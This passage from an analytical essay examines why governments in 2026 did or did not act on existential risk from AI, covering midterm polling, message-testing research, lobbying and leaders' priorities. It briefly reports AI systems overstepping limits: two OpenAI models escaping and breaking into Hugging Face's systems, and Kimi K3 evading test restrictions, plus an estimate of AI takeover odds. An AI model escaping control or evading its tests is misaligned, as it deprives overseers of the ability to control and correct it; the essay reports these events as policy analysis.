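He could do so safely because few people base their vote on AI. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 percent of 3,917 registered voters surveyed between 28 September and 4 October called the economy very important to their vote. *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (Zhou, 2026) gives the figure for AI as 44 percent. Even that overstates AI's weight, because people who rate issues one at a time can call all of them important. When 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts had to choose from a list of issues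 in May, only 2 percent picked AI first or second, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026).

That poll predates the September warnings, but the order of priorities changed little afterwards. In late October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the war with Iran came first. Voters who cared about AI also had trouble finding a party to support. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that in July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

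### What the midterms decided

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Some had campaigned on reining in AI companies (Mathis, 2026, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). But only 30 percent of adults approved of Trump's performance before the election, and 44 percent of voters told Kiley and colleagues that they saw their vote as one against him. Because voters had so many other reasons to choose Democrats, the result is little evidence of their views on AI and almost none of their views on extinction.

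The US midterm result also came too late to explain what governments did in September, although politicians and companies could anticipate it. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress. The new majorities can investigate and legislate from January, but Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

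Voters had much clearer views on data centres. Mathis reports that several communities voted to restrict them, and Zhou describes a conflict over electricity prices in Ohio. Kiley and colleagues found that 61 percent of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 percent liked such officials. Even among Republicans, about three times as many disliked these officials as liked them.

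These votes are poor evidence of concern about existential risk, because someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still object to a higher electricity bill. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, quote a Virginia Republican who values data centres for keeping the country competitive but worries about the power they use. A local ban may only move a project to another town, and it does not require any developer to test a model. But enough bans could slow the growth of computing power, which might reduce the risk as a side effect.

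### Why fear of extinction does not mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They showed the messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

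Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. People therefore had to choose between messages, while on a rating scale they could have called all of them important. Each message appeared about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 ÷ 18), or roughly 3,500 times in all. A score near zero means that people picked a message as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

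Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message also lowered the average for the mental health theme, because an average can depend heavily on wording when a theme has only three messages.

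A more basic limit of the test is that something must come last in a forced ranking, so the message at the bottom may still persuade many people. Respondents also only said what would move them, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition. Trippenbach and most of the co-authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy. But they say early warnings about extinction moved them to act, so the result goes against their own experience.

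In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly after the one-sentence warning about extinction risk from AI in May 2023 and barely moved during the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news broke of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

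Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. China's rules on AI companions, for example, protect minors but require no test for loss of control. In the US Senate, though, concern about children's safety helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, and so left states free to regulate frontier models as well.

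Voters explain even less outside the United States. Xi doesn't face a competitive election, and Burnham replaced Starmer without a general election.

### What companies can buy and what they cannot

Companies had more direct ways to influence politicians. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) reports that supporters and opponents of AI had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm campaigns by June 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, founded to elect legislators opposed to AI regulation. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method successfully. But AI companies disagreed about regulation, so the industry's money did not all support the same side.

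Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil-society groups 12 and academics one. EU negotiators still agreed that December to binding duties on general-purpose models. The companies' access evidently did not let them block these duties, although it may have helped them weaken the details.

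AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, suspects that companies also have a subtler kind of influence. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that talk of long-term risk suits AI companies because it never threatens their profits. Companies keep their profits if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if it escapes control and wipes out humanity. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for harm it causes now. The paper adds that extinction seems a politically neutral concern because everyone opposes it, whereas action on present harms requires politicians to choose between competing interests.

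The usual reply is that if this were true, companies would welcome rules on frontier risk, but many have opposed them. In 2023 the governments of France and Germany, home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, fought binding European duties. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and Microsoft and Meta backed the ban on state AI laws. The argument also leaves out the cases between full control and extinction, where a company can lose a lot of money as soon as a government takes a risk seriously. In June 2026, US officials decided that Anthropic's newest models were dangerous, and the company had to withdraw them for more than two weeks.

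Loi and colleagues' claim is more convincing if it is about voluntary measures. A company that issues a warning and then promises to regulate itself gives up little and may improve its reputation. Companies got that kind of response in London in 2023 and in Washington in September 2026. The claim less easily explains why Anthropic asked for a law that would let government block unsafe releases.

Company influence helps explain why binding duties are rare, but it doesn't by itself explain why the same American companies face such duties in Europe and not at home. The simplest explanation is that European leaders had few frontier developers of their own to protect. That reflects both company influence and leaders' priorities, which are hard to separate because a leader who wants growth will listen to companies even if they don't lobby.

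### What policymakers believe

Governments might also neglect the risk because the people in charge don't believe in it. Direct evidence about their beliefs is scarce. Nathan and Hyams's 16 interviews, which predate ChatGPT, can't show how common any belief is.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) offers more recent but indirect evidence. In an April 2026 survey, senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93 percent picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent picked AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff nearly agreed on both, though they differed widely on health care. The staff were judging voters' concerns, so they may personally have been much more worried about AI. But they judged the voters fairly well, and a legislator who hears that hardly anyone will base their vote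 on AI has little reason to spend time on it.

Individual politicians can change their minds quickly. Burnham changed his within months, and Mike Rogers credited a single executive, Amodei, with changing his. Burnham and Rogers both had direct contact with people who build AI, which most legislators lack. Both also chose to publicise their change of mind, and nobody counts the conversations that leave a politician's view unchanged.

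Some campaigners argue that political will, rather than research, is now the main constraint on reducing the risk. They point to useful measures that governments have not adopted. Trump's advisers recommended compulsory screening of synthetic DNA in 2025, for example, but a year later the law still did not require it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated what more political will could achieve. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if a handful of people in each company work on safety, and about 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since estimated a smaller benefit. These figures are one expert's judgement, and much of the improvement comes from giving researchers more time, so they don't show that research matters less.

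Political will is enough for some measures but not for others. Britain needs no new science to require developers to report accidents, only the political will to do it. But Burnham cannot write an effective rule that models must stay under human control when his own institute says nobody knows how to guarantee it. In that case, more political will would help mainly by leading the government to fund research or slow development until the research catches up.

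### Why some events change policy

The amount of damage an event does is a poor guide to how much policy changes.

| Event | Immediate harm | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Little | The EU added general-purpose models to a bill it was already considering. |
| Anthropic's Mythos announcement, April 2026 | None known | Washington set up reviews of models' hacking ability. |
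| Escape of two OpenAI models, July 2026 | A break-in at Hugging Face | Neither Washington nor London put a new duty on developers. |
| Kimi K3's evasion of test restrictions, August 2026 | None known | Beijing took no known action against the model. |
| Attack on Britain's benefits department, November 2026 | Some services went offline | London reviewed its own cyber defences. |

The comparison between Mythos and the OpenAI escape is the most useful, because the two events happened only three months apart under the same president. Officials changed policy after Anthropic announced a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, but not after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Mythos involved hacking tools that China might obtain, so it fitted the security agencies' existing work and Trump's existing goals. The OpenAI escape involved no foreign enemy, and the obvious remedy was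 to inspect American AI companies, which Trump's allies feared would slow the companies down.

The difference may also be due to a lack of legal power, since no federal law covers accidents inside a laboratory. But Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models even though his legal basis was also weak. Officials who want to intervene seem able to find a power to use, at least for a few weeks.

An event can also take effect slowly. The OpenAI escape added to the concern behind the developers' warnings in September, and British MPs cited recent incidents when they asked for new powers in November. In August the escape would have seemed to have failed to prompt government action, but that judgment may change by 2028. Five events are too few to establish a rule, but they show that events help explain when governments act, and that leaders' existing aims help explain which remedy they choose.

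### Sunak, Starmer and Burnham

Three British prime ministers gave existential risk from AI very different amounts of attention. Sunak held a summit on it, Starmer put growth first, and Burnham made human control of AI the theme of Britain's G20 presidency. Statements and summit plans changed with each prime minister, as we would expect if leaders' priorities matter.

Other things changed along with Britain's leaders. Starmer replaced a Conservative government, and six months later Trump returned to power in Britain's closest ally. The change from Starmer to Burnham is a cleaner comparison, but Burnham took office shortly before the OpenAI escape and the developers' warnings, so the handover alone can't explain his change in emphasis. A handover alone can't explain Sunak's either, because his emphasis changed sharply in 2023 while he was already prime minister.

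Despite these differences, all three prime ministers left frontier developers without a binding duty to submit models for testing, even though Labour had promised one in its manifesto. The leaders' differences can't explain this shared outcome, but their desire for AI investment could, and so could their dependence on American companies for access to models. The British comparison therefore supports a strong effect of leaders on statements and a moderate one on institutions, but it can't show the effect of a priority that all three held.

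### Trump in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Trump revoked developers' duty to report on their models, and in June 2026 his officials took two models off the market. His main aim both times was American dominance in AI, so his priorities alone can't explain the change. The most likely cause is the Mythos announcement.

By then, some of Trump's advisers had also changed roles, his administration had quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models, and an election was approaching. The quarrel can't be the whole explanation, since officials also restrained OpenAI. Electoral pressure is a weaker explanation, because conservatives were no more worried about extinction than in 2023 and few voters ranked AI as a high priority.

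His response in September supports a more limited claim, that his priorities predict his responses to the two warnings better than public opinion does. His aim of beating China fits both the restrictions in June and the voluntary accord in September. The test is imperfect because the two warnings differed in scope.

When the new Congress sits in 2027, Trump will still be president, but a party that promised to restrain AI companies will control both houses. If Congress passes a law on frontier models and he vetoes it, his priorities will have decided the matter directly. If he signs it, voters and legislators will have mattered more than they did in 2026.

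### Three capitals in September 2026

American developers' warnings alone can't explain why the American, Chinese and British governments reacted differently, because all three heard the same warnings in the same month. Trump dismissed the danger before accepting the voluntary accord. China's foreign ministry rejected calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, while Xi repeated that people must control AI. Burnham asked the United Nations to take the warnings seriously and offered to lead talks.

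Leaders' priorities can decide whether existential risk from AI gets policy attention, but so can their countries' situations. In a slowdown, the United States would lose its lead and China might be stuck in second place. Britain would lose much less, since foreign companies own most of the frontier models its people use. Britain was also about to chair the G20, and Trump was weeks away from an election. A different British prime minister might have made a similar speech, and a more worried American president might still have hesitated to slow American companies while China continued.

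A fairer comparison would match countries in similar positions whose leaders have different priorities. France and Germany come close, since both opposed binding European rules in 2023. In September 2026, Germany's chancellor was among the first to sign the call for mandatory testing of frontier models, and France's president was not. That suggests a leader can depart from a country's earlier position. But the comparison does not isolate the leader's effect, because France still had Mistral to protect, while Germany's Aleph Alpha had never become a comparable rival to the leading laboratories.
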